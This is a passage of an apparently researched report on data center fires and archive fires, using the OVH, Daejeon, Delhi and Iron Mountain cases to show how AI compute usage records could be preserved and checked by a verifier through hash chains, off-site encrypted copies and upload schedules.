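About a week after the fire, TechRadar's *OVH says it doesn't hold backups for some systems* reported that some customer data was unrecoverable. Whether customers lost everything depended largely on where their backups were stored. Olivia Grégoire, a French junior minister, assured the Assemblée nationale that the state's IT departments systematically kept duplicate backups. Other customers had relied on OVH to back up their data.

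One of them was France Bati Courtage, which runs a network of brokers for building work. It rented a virtual server from OVH and paid extra for automatic daily backups. In the contract, OVH promised to make three copies of each backup and store them somewhere "physically isolated" from the server's infrastructure. But all the copies were in the same building as the server, and they all burned. France Bati Courtage learned this on 3 April, 24 days after the fire.

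In its *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023*, the commercial court in Lille (Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole) held OVH liable for the lost backups. OVH had argued that the service was only a local backup. It also pleaded force majeure, which legally excuses a party from a duty because of an event it could neither foresee nor prevent, and its contract listed fires among such events. The judges struck out that clause. They reasoned that backups are useful only after a disaster, so a clause that releases the company whenever there is a disaster removes its main obligation under the contract. They also noted that OVH had 32 data centers on 13 sites and could easily have put a copy in another one. A 2017 backup policy that OVH had submitted to the court recommended doing so.

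OVH won the part of the case about the fire itself. The court found it surprising that the company had built part of the site from shipping containers without automatic extinguishing, but the design broke no law, and France Bati Courtage had not shown that it caused or worsened the destruction. The judges therefore treated the fire and the loss of the backups as separate matters. An operator that loses its usage records in a fire could likewise be at fault for keeping every copy where the fire could reach it, even if it was not to blame for the fire.

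France Bati Courtage had asked for almost €6.5 million and received €94,102, plus €7,000 toward its legal costs. It received less than it asked for mostly because it could not prove the rest of its losses. For example, it got nothing for web addresses it said the fire had destroyed, because it had no evidence that they had existed. The company also still had old backups and could have obtained another copy from a contractor, the court found. The court therefore put the loss at a tenth of the websites' book value of €264,720. A verifier who is told that a fire destroyed usage records can likewise ask what shows that the records existed before the fire and who else may have a copy.

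The court also refused to apply a contract term that would have capped OVH's liability at €1,800.48. The Paris bar association (Barreau de Paris, 2023) used the case to illustrate how French law treats standard terms that favor one side too heavily.

The same court had rejected a claim by the company Adomos in June 2022 because Adomos had rented servers without the backup option and was responsible for its own copies. According to DCD, more than 130 customers had joined a group action by early 2023, but the case had not yet reached a court.

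### A server that survived the fire and lost its data afterwards

The software company Bluepad managed its own backups. OVH's documents and management console showed Bluepad's main server in SBG1 and its backup server in SBG2, but after the fire OVH told the company that both had been in SBG2. Bluepad had relied on the wrong location when planning its backups and, as the Lille court observed in a passage that DCD quotes, had no way of checking it. A verifier that accepted an operator's inventory of where its records were stored would run the same risk, even if the operator believed the inventory was correct.

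On 1 April 2021 OVH announced that it had recovered Bluepad's backup server. The data was still on the drive, but OVH's staff switched the server on before handing it over, without telling Bluepad. An automatic script then erased files it classed as old, and Bluepad got back an empty server. Blocks and Files reports that the court held OVH liable for this loss as well, and in March 2023 ordered it to pay €153,837 of the roughly €330,000 Bluepad had claimed.

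These facts are hard to reconcile with the destruction of SBG2. If both servers were in that building, at least one drive survived in readable condition. Otherwise, OVH's second account of their location was also wrong. Either possibility is a reason to examine drives individually, because the destruction of a building does not prove that everything inside it was lost.

The deletion shows how surviving records can disappear through ordinary carelessness. Many systems delete old logs automatically to save space. Suppose the example cluster's servers delete activity logs after 14 days, and a fire next door forces the operator to switch the servers off. When the operator restarts them three weeks later, every log on the drives is past the limit, and the routine can erase all of them within minutes without anyone having decided to destroy them. An operator that wanted the records gone could restart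 the servers in the same way and blame the routine.

Evidence from before the restart would help to separate the two if it showed whether the deletion routine was in place before the fire, who ordered the restart, and whether that person knew what was on the drives. Copying the drives before switching anything on would avoid the problem. The wreckage needs similar care. OVH had to dismantle SBG2's steel frame while experts were still waiting to examine the suspected starting points of the fire, and BEA-RI noted that the work received particular attention for that reason.

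Neither judgment is necessarily final. OVH appealed the ruling for France Bati Courtage and announced it would also appeal in the Bluepad case, but no appeal ruling in either case appears to be public. The appeals concern what OVH owed its customers, so a reversal would not recover Bluepad's files or explain why the UPS failed.

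## Does losing the servers have to mean losing the records?

In Strasbourg, whether customers' data survived depended largely on where the backups were. Two more recent fires followed the same pattern. The fire in Daejeon, South Korea, is well documented because state auditors examined the data center afterwards. In the Delhi fire, two companies reported losing logs of user activity, which are close to what an AI operator would lose.

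### Daejeon: 96 destroyed systems and an unclear number of copies

South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs data centers for the government. On 26 September 2025, workers at its Daejeon center were moving lithium-ion batteries from a fifth-floor server room to the basement to separate them from the servers. One battery sparked and caught fire, and the whole room burned out, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by the country's national committee on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회).

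Early reports said that 647 systems were down. BEST Magazine, a battery trade publication, reported that the fire had destroyed 96 of them and that NIRS had switched off the other 551 to protect them from the heat. By 23 October the total had risen to 709, which the committee describes as every system in the center. Presumably all 709 had been down from the start and NIRS's first list was incomplete. An honest operator's first count of its losses can therefore be almost a tenth too low.

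Accounts differ on how many systems had backups. In the first days, a source at the interior ministry said that only one of the 96 systems, a file store called G-Drive, had no backup and that the other 95 had copies online or offline. In September 2026, the state auditors said that NIRS had also left the National Fire Agency's big-data store out of its backups and that its data is permanently lost too, as 김 (2026) reported in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공*. Either the ministry source overlooked this store or NIRS did not count it as a separate system.

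The auditors also found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their backups in the same server room as the originals. If the fire burned only the 96 systems in one room, it cannot have destroyed both copies of all 237, although 김 writes as though it did. If that room was typical of the center, about 32 of its systems had their backups there too. The ministry's claim about 95 backups may therefore have been true only before the fire.

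NIRS said it sent remote backups to a center in the city of Gongju, but The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported that these covered only 352 systems. It also reported that 28 systems had standby servers ready to take over and 19 had only replicated storage. None of the 96 destroyed systems had standby servers. The auditors later counted 54 systems with disaster recovery, close to the combined total of 47. NIRS used only seven of the 54 in the recovery.

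Reports also differ on how many people lost files on G-Drive. The same article gave 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies, while The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* counted 125,000 actual users. The larger figure probably includes everyone who could have used the drive. The drive's 858 terabytes are consistent with either figure, since they average 6.9 gigabytes per person for 125,000 users or 4.5 for 191,000, both under the 30-gigabyte limit for each official.

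### What came back after the Daejeon fire

NIRS had 110 systems running again by 2 October, 450 by 23 October and 693 by 14 November. It moved the last 16 to its center in Daegu and finished the recovery on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

These totals count working services, not recovered data, and engineers can restart a service with an empty database. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that more than 60 percent of the data had been recovered, but that figure was based on the 450 of 709 services that were working again. G-Drive's contents were never recovered, and the published totals do not show how much of the other systems' data came from Gongju.

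Some of the documents on G-Drive were also stored elsewhere. Lim Jeonggyu, an interior ministry official, said that documents for approval and reporting were also kept in a separate system, Onnara, and that he believed all final reports had survived there. Drafts and working files had no such backup. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive, so its losses were especially heavy. Similarly, if an AI operator had sent its verifier monthly summaries, the summaries would survive a fire but the detailed logs behind them would be lost.

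### What police and auditors found in Daejeon

Police had booked five people for professional negligence by late October 2025. They alleged that the two companies that won the battery contract had illegally subcontracted the work and falsified employment records to make the subcontractor's workers look like their own. The auditors likewise found that two unregistered firms had done the work. The workers had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks and not insulated the cables properly.

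NIRS made the damage worse. It asked firefighters to avoid spraying water because it feared for the network, and they did not begin spraying until 11:13 p.m., about three hours after the fire started. It had also refused a fire-safety inspection on the grounds that server rooms were a security zone, so the fire service did not check the room that later burned. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) dates the inspection request to five months before the fire, but 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* gives April 2024, which is 17 months before, and 김 gives May 2024.

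The auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, including the lost work files and the public's wasted time. NIRS had put its direct losses at 59.7 billion won.

Neither the police allegations nor press accounts of the audit describe the fire as an attempt to destroy data. The falsified employment records would have concealed illegal subcontracting, a reason for falsifying them that is unrelated to anything on the servers. A verifier who found falsified papers after a fire at an AI data center would likewise need to work out what they were meant to hide before treating them as evidence that the fire was staged.

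### Delhi: lost usage records and a disputed backup

The Delhi fire broke out at about 2:47 a.m. on 5 June 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026). The site belongs to STT Global Data Centres India, a joint venture of Singapore's ST Telemedia and India's Tata Communications. The operator said the fire mainly damaged one data hall.

Reuters reporters Kalra and Vengattil spoke to two of the affected companies. Matrix Cellular, which sells international SIM cards, said it had lost customer data, usage records, support history and billing data, and might have lost access to more than 20 years of information. R2 Net, an internet provider, said the fire had affected tracking data that law enforcement used to monitor illegal activity online. R2 Net put its losses at $2 million. People Matters reported that the company's chief executive estimated the equipment losses alone at 20 million rupees,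 about a tenth of that amount.

R2 Net's data is the closest parallel to AI usage records because an outside authority, the police, relied on it. The police would still have any extracts they had already obtained, but they could get further data only if R2 Net could recover it.

Tata Communications said it had restored service to all customers who subscribed to its recovery and backup services. But Matrix's chief executive, Gaurav Khanna, complained after 20 days that nothing had been restored and said, "If there is a backup it should have been restored by now." Both statements could be true if Matrix had not bought the backup service or if its subscription did not cover this data. The public reports do not show which was the case, so finding out would require the contract.

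Tata later told the stock exchange that it had recovered most of the affected customers' data and that only "limited cases" still needed validation and rebuilding. It added that some customers with systems in several locations had no disruption, according to w.media's *Tata Communications recovers majority of data following Next-Gen Tower fire* (2026). The quoted statement did not mention Matrix, and one customer can lose everything even when a company recovers most of the data in a hall.

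Novamesh, a Tata Communications subsidiary, wrote to Matrix on 15 June that the fire was "clearly an unfortunate force majeure event". That was ten days after the fire, when nobody had established the cause. The Lille court's reasoning about Strasbourg suggests that even if force majeure excused the interruption of service, it would not automatically excuse a missing backup. Indian courts, though, would apply Indian law and the terms of Matrix's contract.

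The Delhi fire authorities found that the fire started in lithium battery units but did not determine why they ignited. On 23 June the operator told R2 Net that an independent analysis of the cause would take five to seven weeks, or until about 11 August. No findings appear to be public as of late 2026. Reports also disagree about who the tenant was. According to IANS's *Fire brought under control at Delhi leased premises, services stable* (2026), Tata told the exchange that the fire was at a company leasing Tata's premises, whereas w.media described Tata as leasing the data center. A verifier would need to settle this early because it helps establish who controlled the hall and who could enter it after the fire.

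### Fixing the contents of a record in advance

Hash commitments, the short fingerprints described earlier, can protect a whole series of records. Suppose the example cluster closes its usage file at the end of every hour and sends the verifier the file's hash, typically a string of 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces the same string.

To chain the commitments together, the operator includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

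h(n) = H(h(n−1), R(n))

Here R(n) is the record for hour n, H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash sent to the verifier. The hash for 3 p.m. depends on the 3 p.m. record and the 2 p.m. hash, and therefore on every earlier record. If the operator rewrites Tuesday's records on Friday, the recalculated hashes will differ from those the verifier already holds. Inserting or omitting an hour has the same effect.

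The verifier should keep every hash in the chain, not just the latest. If a fire destroys one hour's records, nobody can recalculate the chain through that hour, but the verifier can start from the stored hash at the end of that hour and check all later records.

Each accelerator also needs its own hashes. If the whole cluster shared a single hourly hash, a fire that destroyed the records of 2,000 accelerators would make it impossible to check the records of the other 8,000, because recomputing the hash requires all 10,000. Separate hashes for every accelerator take up 320 kilobytes an hour, or 2.8 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

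Some records are easy to guess. An idle accelerator might produce the same few lines every hour, and the verifier could hash those lines and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. But the operator must keep the random numbers as safe as the records, because no one can match a surviving record to its hash without its number.

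A commitment can prove that a log is unaltered, but it cannot restore a lost one, because a 32-byte hash cannot hold a megabyte of log data. After a fire, the verifier could still use the hashes to detect a replacement log that the operator had made up, or to authenticate a genuine copy found on an engineer's laptop. Without a copy, the verifier would know that the operator had committed to some file for each hour, but not what the accelerators had done.

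### Copies that somebody else holds

To preserve the contents, the operator has to send a copy of the records themselves out of the building. It can encrypt each hour's file before depositing it with the verifier or a third party, such as a storage company that both sides accept. The holder can store the file safely without being able to read it.

An encrypted copy of the records is useless if the only key was in the building that burned. A dishonest operator with sole control of the key could also claim that the fire had destroyed it, leaving the verifier unable to read the records.

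One solution is to split the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and give one each to the operator, the verifier and the third party. The verifier then cannot read the files alone, and the operator cannot block access by losing its share. However, the verifier and the third party can open the files without the operator, so the operator has to trust the third party not to do so improperly.

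The verifier must also check that the encrypted files contain what they should. An operator could upload meaningless data during a forbidden run and blame a software fault when someone opened it. Regular test openings would make that excuse much less useful. In each test, the verifier picks an hour at random, the operator decrypts that hour's file in the verifier's presence, and they compare the contents with the hash. If 29 days of a year's uploads were meaningless, opening 40 random hours from that year would have about a 96 percent chance of revealing the problem.

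An honest operator also needs protection in case a verifier or storage company loses files. The recipient should return a signed receipt for every upload, and the operator should keep the receipts at another site. After a fire, the receipts would show which records the operator had delivered and when.

### Separation by hazard

A copy in a second building protects the records only against hazards that cannot reach both buildings. The 237 systems in Daejeon had backups that would survive a broken drive but not a fire in the room. In Strasbourg, the fire in one building spread to part of its neighbor. Two data centers in different towns may still be exposed to flooding from the same river, and one administrator may be able to delete files in both.

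| Where the second copy is | Fire in the data hall | Fire across the site | Flood in the district | Mistaken or deliberate deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room | Lost | Lost | Lost if below the water line | Usually lost |
| Neighboring building | Usually safe | Possibly lost | Lost if below the water line | Usually lost |
| Another city, mirrored live | Safe | Safe | Safe if outside the flood area | Lost if the mirror repeats the deletion |
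| Another city, in storage that the operator can add to but not erase | Safe | Safe | Safe if outside the flood area | Safe |

After the Daejeon fire, NIRS offered three cloud companies at its Daegu center free space in Gongju for backup tapes, according to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화*. The companies declined and chose to send encrypted data to Gongju continuously over a dedicated line. NIRS and the companies argued that staff usually carry tapes away only once a month, or every two to three weeks at best, so a disaster could destroy up to a month of data. Critics wanted both methods, but an industry source called that wasteful duplication.

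The companies were right about the delay, but the critics also had a point, because a live mirror that keeps no older versions copies deletions as well as new data, while an administrator cannot remotely erase a tape on a shelf in Gongju. For usage records, the operator can avoid both problems by continuously sending new records to storage that blocks deletion before an agreed date.

Who controls the copies matters most if the disaster may have been staged. An operator that stores its records at two of its own sites 500 kilometers apart is well protected against an accidental fire, but its staff can destroy both copies. Someone the operator cannot instruct should therefore hold at least one copy.

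Keeping the hazard away from the original records also helps, which was the purpose of the battery work in Daejeon. A year after the fire, the interior ministry was still moving batteries out of server rooms (한, 2026, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*). The ministry planned to have disaster recovery for 97 important systems by 2028 and to prepare replacement facilities before closing the Daejeon center in 2030.

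### How much activity can a gap hide?

If all earlier records are safely off site, a fire can erase only those made since the last upload. The computation missing from the records is then at most the number of accelerators times the speed of each times the time since that upload. For one hour on the example cluster, that is 10,000 accelerators × 4×10^14 operations per second × 3,600 seconds, or about 1.4×10^22 operations.

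| Upload interval | Most operations that a fire can hide | Share of a run of 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.4×10^22 | 0.14% |
| One day | 3.5×10^23 | 3.5% |
| One week | 2.4×10^24 | 24% |
| Three weeks | 7.3×10^24 | 73% |
| 30 days | 1.0×10^25 | 104% |

If records were uploaded monthly, a fire at the end of the month could erase all the records of a training run above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Hourly uploads would limit the loss to the last hour of records, since the rest would already be stored elsewhere. Daily uploads would be enough to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, but losing a day's records could still hide a 22-hour repeat of GPT-3's training.

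How often a cluster should upload its records depends on its size. The example cluster takes 29 days to perform 10^25 operations, while a cluster ten times as large takes just under three. Weekly uploads would easily be frequent enough for the example cluster but not for the larger one. A rule could therefore limit the number of operations between uploads and let each operator work out its own schedule. If the limit were 10^23 operations, the example cluster would have to upload about every seven hours and the larger one about every 42 minutes.

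These are upper limits. They assume that every accelerator worked at the full useful rate throughout the gap, and an accidental fire will on average happen halfway between two uploads. But an upload protects records only after it arrives, so if the transfer takes 20 minutes, the largest gap under an hourly schedule is an hour and 20 minutes.

### Would it cost too much?

NIRS left G-Drive out of its backups because the store was so large. Whether an AI operator could give the same reason for not backing up its records depends on which records it means. If each accelerator in the example cluster produced one megabyte of activity logs an hour, the cluster would produce 10 gigabytes an hour, which needs a connection of about 22 megabits a second. A year of these logs would take up 88 terabytes, about a tenth of the size of G-Drive.

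ZDNet Korea notes that continuous synchronization is the most expensive form of disaster recovery and that even large Korean companies have hesitated to adopt it. The price is high because it covers systems that can take over a service immediately. A verifier only needs the logs to survive and can wait a few days to read them, so the operator does not have to pay for standby servers.

Copies of model weights are much bulkier. If each accelerator saves up to 80 gigabytes once every ten days, the cluster produces up to 80 terabytes a day and would fill a store the size of G-Drive in 11 days. Sending all of this to another city would be expensive. The operator could instead send the hash of every snapshot, and the verifier would then choose a random 1 percent for the operator to send in full. A forbidden run on 1,000 accelerators for 30 days would leave about 3,000 snapshots, so about 30 would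 be off site before any fire. Network taps produce even more data, and the operator could copy only a small sample of that too.

### Could the copies reveal trade secrets?

An off-site copy gives thieves another target, and activity logs can show what a company is working on. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. Encrypting the files with a split key addresses most of this risk while they are in storage. The size of each upload could still reveal when the cluster was busy, so the operator should pad all files to the same length.

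The risk returns when somebody opens the files. Baker and colleagues suggest building small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The parties could decrypt the records inside one of these clusters, which would check the logs against the rules and report only whether the logged chip use complied. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster can be secure enough for rival states to trust. Until somebody does, the parties could routinely open only the records from a few randomly chosen hours, and open a complete copy only after a disaster.

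Keeping everything at home has risks too. NIRS also had security reasons for turning away the fire inspectors, and it lost the room anyway.

### What if the connection fails first?

A broken network connection delays hourly uploads. If the link fails on Monday morning and a fire destroys the hall on Thursday morning, the records will have a 72-hour gap. The example cluster could have done about 10^24 operations in that time, a tenth of a run at the European threshold.

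Connections sometimes fail for innocent reasons, including fires. In Delhi, a fire led to an emergency shutdown of Google's networking equipment. A second connection by a separate route would prevent many of the resulting gaps in the records. If both connections fail, the operator could copy the records to encrypted drives every day and have a courier take them away.

The verifier will notice the silence within about an hour and could ask for an explanation at once. It could also require the operator to stop large training jobs if neither the network nor the courier has delivered anything for, say, two days. For the example cluster, this would limit the gap to about 7×10^23 operations. An honest operator would lose some working time but would not have to account for weeks of missing records if a fire followed.

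### What if the uploaded records were false?

Off-site copies limit how much a fire can erase, but they do not ensure that the records are true. An operator could invent harmless-looking logs during a forbidden run and upload them on schedule. The hashes would match and the off-site copy would be complete. A fire could then destroy the accelerators and any local sensor data that contradicted the logs.

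They do force the operator to describe each hour's work before it knows which power readings, network samples or witnesses will later be available, and it cannot revise the account to fit that evidence. False records are also harder to produce if the accelerators and sensors sign their own data before the operator's staff can change it. This protection depends on the security of the devices, which is still unproven.

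The verifier therefore has to compare the records with the hardware while the hardware still exists. If it does this every 90 days, a fire could leave up to 90 days of uploaded records unchecked, time enough for the example cluster to do 3.1×10^25 operations. More frequent inspections would reduce that figure, but uploading every minute would not.

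## Have fires been set to destroy records, and can investigators tell?

People have burned records on purpose. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population register because the German occupiers were using it to find Jews. A company or government that burned records to escape an inquiry would want the fire to look like an accident, so those cases are much harder to identify. A verifier that suspected a staged disaster would have to establish that somebody set the fire, that the purpose was to destroy records, and that the records were actually lost. Proving one of these would not prove the rest. For example, an owner who burns a data hall for the insurance money may destroy usage records only as a side effect.

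### The warehouse in Buenos Aires

On 5 February 2014, a fire broke out at a warehouse in the Barracas district of Buenos Aires where Iron Mountain, a US company, stored documents for other organizations. Employees testified that an alarm sounded at about 8 a.m., but that a guard and a cleaner who went to look saw no fire. According to Notife's *Denuncian que hubo graves fallas en el depósito de Barracas*, the alarm sounded again minutes later in a different part of the building, where flames were already spreading quickly and the sprinklers did not work. A wall later collapsed onto the people fighting the fire, killing ten of them.

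The building held only paper records, as Computerworld reported the next day. Argentina's securities regulator asked every listed company whether it had boxes there. Notife's *Dos bancos, en primer lugar* reported that Banco Patagonia had 65,705 boxes and HSBC had 46,528, while several other large companies had a few hundred each. These figures left out public bodies and unlisted companies. El Cronista carried a report by the newspaper Clarín, which found that a government ministry, the state airline and the Federal Police had also been customers, and that only Iron Mountain had the exact list of contents.

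One customer asked to join the criminal case as a private accuser. It produced a storage contract covering at least 117 boxes of documents that it called essential to its business, and nobody disputed that the contract was genuine. In *N.N. s/incendio u otro estrago s/petición de ser querellante* (2014), the appeals court (Cámara Nacional de Apelaciones en lo Criminal y Correccional) accepted this as enough to show a possible direct loss. The contract could show that the boxes had existed but not what the papers inside them said, and hash commitments have a similar limit.

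### Experts who disagreed about the cause

The first sign of arson came from the warehouse's cameras. According to early press reports, the footage showed the fire starting in three or four separate places, though the prosecutor cautioned that the analysis was incomplete.

In February 2015, fire experts from the Federal Police and from INTI, the state institute for industrial technology, concluded that the fire "could have been" deliberate, according to La Nación's *Una decisión de la Corte Suprema hace avanzar la realización del juicio*. The prosecutors' statement at the time was firmer. It treated physical traces found at the scene as establishing a deliberate fire, and prosecutors relabeled the case accordingly, according to Notife's *A dos años del incendio de Iron Mountain, la causa está paralizada* (2016). In mid-2016, experts from the National Technological University (UTN) ruled out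 a deliberate fire.

Press accounts of the UTN report give its conclusion but not its reasoning, so an outsider can't judge how well it dealt with the traces. But several of those who favored arson had an interest in the outcome. The Federal Police had stored its own records in the warehouse and lost firefighters in the collapse, and its experts helped write the first report. Iron Mountain reportedly believed that the fire could only have been deliberate. The company had reason to prefer that explanation because its sprinklers had failed, and investigators later found that the tank supplying them was empty. None of this shows that the first report was wrong, and INTI agreed with it. A verifier would still do better to choose experts who had no property in the building and no responsibility for its safety.

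By April 2023, the judicial investigation had been unable to determine whether the fire was deliberate or accidental, according to the local station Radio Reflejos.

### Was there a motive?

Many people in Argentina assumed that someone wanted the papers destroyed. Javier Moral, a lawyer for most of the victims' families, repeated the allegation in early 2026 in Radio Nacional's *Caso Iron Mountain*. Sabina Frederic, then the security minister, had earlier said that economic interests were involved (La Voz de San Justo, *Frederic aseguró que en el incendio en Iron Mountain "hubo intereses económicos"*). These are allegations, and no court has found that anyone had such a motive.

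Two investigations made the theory plausible. The tax authority raided HSBC's headquarters in August 2014 as part of a tax-evasion and money-laundering case that had begun that February. According to Private Banker International, bank officials told the agents that the missing documents were in storage with Iron Mountain. This doesn't show that the documents were in the Barracas building, and no published finding connects the bank with the fire. Even proof that the papers had burned there would show only that the bank benefited from the fire.

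The other investigation concerned Iron Mountain itself. El Cronista reported that the tax authority suspected the company of irregular financial transactions worth $17.8 million between 2007 and 2014, and that a judge investigating possible money laundering ordered a search of its offices. The company said in a statement, which appears in La Nación's *Allanaron las oficinas de Iron Mountain*, that it had learned of the accusations only from the press, after the fire. If that is true, it could not have burned the warehouse to frustrate the investigation. To prove that it did, prosecutors would have to show that managers knew about the investigation before 5 February and that relevant papers were in the building.

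A large shared archive also makes it easy to find someone with a motive for arson. The warehouse had so many banks, utilities and public bodies as customers that at least one would probably have been under investigation whenever it burned. The same applies to a cloud data center with thousands of tenants. If a hall holds only one operator's accelerators, far fewer people could gain from the loss of its usage records, so evidence that the operator was about to be inspected would be a stronger reason to suspect arson.

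Proof of arson would not prove that someone set the fire to destroy records. Early reports also considered whether an employee who was in a dispute with the company or suffering from depression had started the fire. At an AI data center, a saboteur or an angry contractor could destroy an honest operator's records.

### Where the prosecutions stand

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Police and INTI experts point to a deliberate fire |
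| Mid-2016 | UTN experts rule out a deliberate fire |
| December 2020 | The appeals court annuls 17 indictments because of defects in the investigation |
| December 2022 | The appeals court upholds indictments against 18 people |
| April 2023 | A judge sends the 18 to trial |
| September 2026 | The Supreme Court rejects three defendants' attempts to stop the trial |

The accused include managers of Iron Mountain and former city officials responsible for inspections. They face charges of negligently causing a fatal fire and negligent injury, as Cadena 3's *La Corte Suprema avanza en el juicio por el incendio* and Página 12's *Se confirmó la elevación a juicio de la investigación por el incendio* (2026) report. Nobody faces trial for arson or destroying documents. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals on formal grounds and did not rule on how the fire began.

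The negligence charges suggest that prosecutors no longer expect to prove arson, but a conviction would not rule it out, because an empty sprinkler tank could have made either an accidental or a deliberate fire worse. Likewise, if investigators blamed poor fire protection for the destruction of an AI data hall, the verifier would still need to know what started the fire.

### How much does suspicious timing prove?

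Another fire broke out on the same site less than two weeks after the judge sent the case to trial in April 2023. Gabriela Cerruti, the president's spokeswoman, wrote on Twitter that Iron Mountain's buildings burned every time a court case against the rich and powerful advanced, and that this was no coincidence.

The coincidence in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the case has been through more than a decade of indictments, appeals and hearings, and a fire on almost any date would have come soon after some legal step. Investigators had also spent nine years by 2023 with the chance to collect evidence about the first fire, so burning more paper would probably have done little to stop that trial. To argue that the second fire protected somebody in a different case, Cerruti would have had to identify the case and the missing documents.

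Iron Mountain's history raised suspicions too. Radio Reflejos counted seven fires at the company's warehouses worldwide, five of them declared deliberate. A news report preserved by Conservation OnLine describes three Iron Mountain fires within 12 days in March 1997, which investigators linked and declared arson. If those three are among the five, one arsonist could have set most of the deliberate fires. The news report gives no motive.

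In 2006, two Iron Mountain buildings, in London and Ottawa, burned a day apart. Computerwoche's *Two Iron Mountain facilities hit by fire* reported that roofing work was the suspected cause in Ottawa, so the fires may not have been a campaign against the company, despite their timing. The company expected to lose every record in London, whereas in Ottawa about 3 percent of the files were damaged and less than half a percent were beyond repair.

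### Suspected cover-ups with ordinary explanations

In February 2015 a fire at Argentina's presidential palace burned records of who had entered and left through one of its entrances. The government disclosed the fire a month later. Dubove (2015) wrote that the records might have been relevant to the late prosecutor Alberto Nisman's allegation that the president and senior officials had covered up Iran's involvement in a 1994 bombing. Cabinet chief Aníbal Fernández attributed the fire to overloaded old wires and said he had been told that everything was backed up.

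Old wiring is a common cause of fires, but here the explanation came from the government under suspicion, so it carries less weight than an independent investigator's finding. The claim about backups would have been easier to check. If a complete copy existed, the government could have produced it, and anyone could have searched it for a particular visitor, whatever had caused the fire.

Investigators had better evidence of an accident in the 2025 fire at the headquarters of Apross, a public health insurer in the Argentine province of Córdoba. Firefighters and a court-appointed electrical engineer traced the fire to a probable fault in LED lighting on the second floor, La Voz reported. They could identify the part of the floor where it began and the materials that probably burned first, which must have been easier because the fire damaged only part of the building. Although the fire was found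 to be accidental, prosecutors charged two maintenance managers, according to La Voz de San Justo.

### How investigators classify a fire

NFPA 921, a widely used guide from the US National Fire Protection Association, sets out a method for investigating fires. Investigators first try to locate the origin. They then ask what supplied the heat, what caught fire first and what brought the two together. They can put the cause into one of four traditional classes only after these steps.

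| Class | Meaning | Possible example at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nobody meant to start a fire there or to spread it | A battery fails during maintenance |
| Natural | The fire began without direct human action | Lightning strikes the building |
| Incendiary | Somebody deliberately started a fire where there should not have been one | A staged disaster, or an attack by an outsider |
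| Undetermined | The evidence does not establish the cause with enough certainty | The origin lies under a collapsed floor |

A fire classed as "accidental" may result from gross negligence or bad luck, and one classed as "incendiary" may be arson by anyone, for any reason. US federal investigators announced that somebody had deliberately set the 2013 fire in West, Texas, which led to an explosion at a fertilizer plant and killed 15 people. But they named no suspect and offered a $50,000 reward for information, according to ABA Journal's *Fertilizer plant explosion and fire that killed 15 in Texas in 2013*. If investigators reached the same conclusion about a fire at an AI data center, the verifier would know that it was deliberate but not whether the operator was behind it.

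### Why ruling out accidents does not prove arson

Since 2011, NFPA 921 has rejected the reasoning that somebody must have set a fire if the investigator finds no accidental cause. Investigators call this reasoning negative corpus. Eliminating explanations is a normal part of science, but the remaining one also needs evidence of its own. Otherwise, a fire would count as arson whenever the investigator overlooked or wrongly dismissed its accidental cause.

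Suppose investigators study 100 fires, of which 90 were accidents and 10 were deliberate. They correctly identify the cause of 90 percent of the accidents but wrongly rule out the true cause of the other 9. If they call every remaining fire arson, they will be wrong in 9 of 19 cases, or nearly half.

Elimination is especially difficult in data centers because so much of the equipment could start a fire. If each server in the example cluster had eight accelerators and six power supplies, the hall would contain 1,250 servers and 7,500 power supplies, plus any batteries and switchgear. After a total loss, investigators could not examine each item closely enough to rule it out.

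Several points of origin do not prove arson either. Burning material can fall and start a second fire some distance from the first, and one electrical fault can ignite equipment in two rooms, as may have happened in Strasbourg. The report of three or four starting points in Buenos Aires was therefore a good reason to look for more evidence, but it did not prove that the fire was set deliberately.

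Investigators have also been wrong about what counts as a sign of arson. According to Washingtonian (2012), anecdotal evidence, faulty assumptions and myths have distorted arson investigations in the United States and abroad. In one disputed case, a Massachusetts court convicted James Carver of arson and murder. *Expert Witnesses Debate Cause of Deadly Fire* (andrewqmr) reports that a retired fire-safety engineer testified 34 years after the conviction that the prosecution's theory of how the fire began was wrong. A retired state trooper defended the theory but acknowledged that it rested partly on scientifically invalid testimony.

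Courts can also convict when the physical evidence seems to favor an accident. An Australian jury found a hotel's then-owner and his son guilty of arson for gain over a 2014 fire, although two fire chemists thought an electrical fault was the likely cause. The seven-day trial examined what the two men did before, during and after the fire, according to the Bendigo Advertiser's *Junction Hotel arson trial*. Proving that a disaster was staged could similarly depend more on people's conduct than on the wreckage.

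A jury in Baltimore convicted a business owner of conspiring to burn down his own premises and defrauding his insurer of more than $15 million, according to *Baltimore Business Owner Convicted After Trial on Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, 2019). In that case and the Australian one, prosecutors proved a plan to make money. To prove concealment, they would need evidence that the owner wanted to destroy particular records.

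### What the fire leaves behind

A severe fire destroys much of the evidence of its cause. Heat melts wiring and consumes materials that a laboratory could have tested. Hot gases can also collect under a room's ceiling until nearly everything in the room ignites at once, which is called flashover. After that, the deepest burns may show where the most air came in rather than where the fire began.

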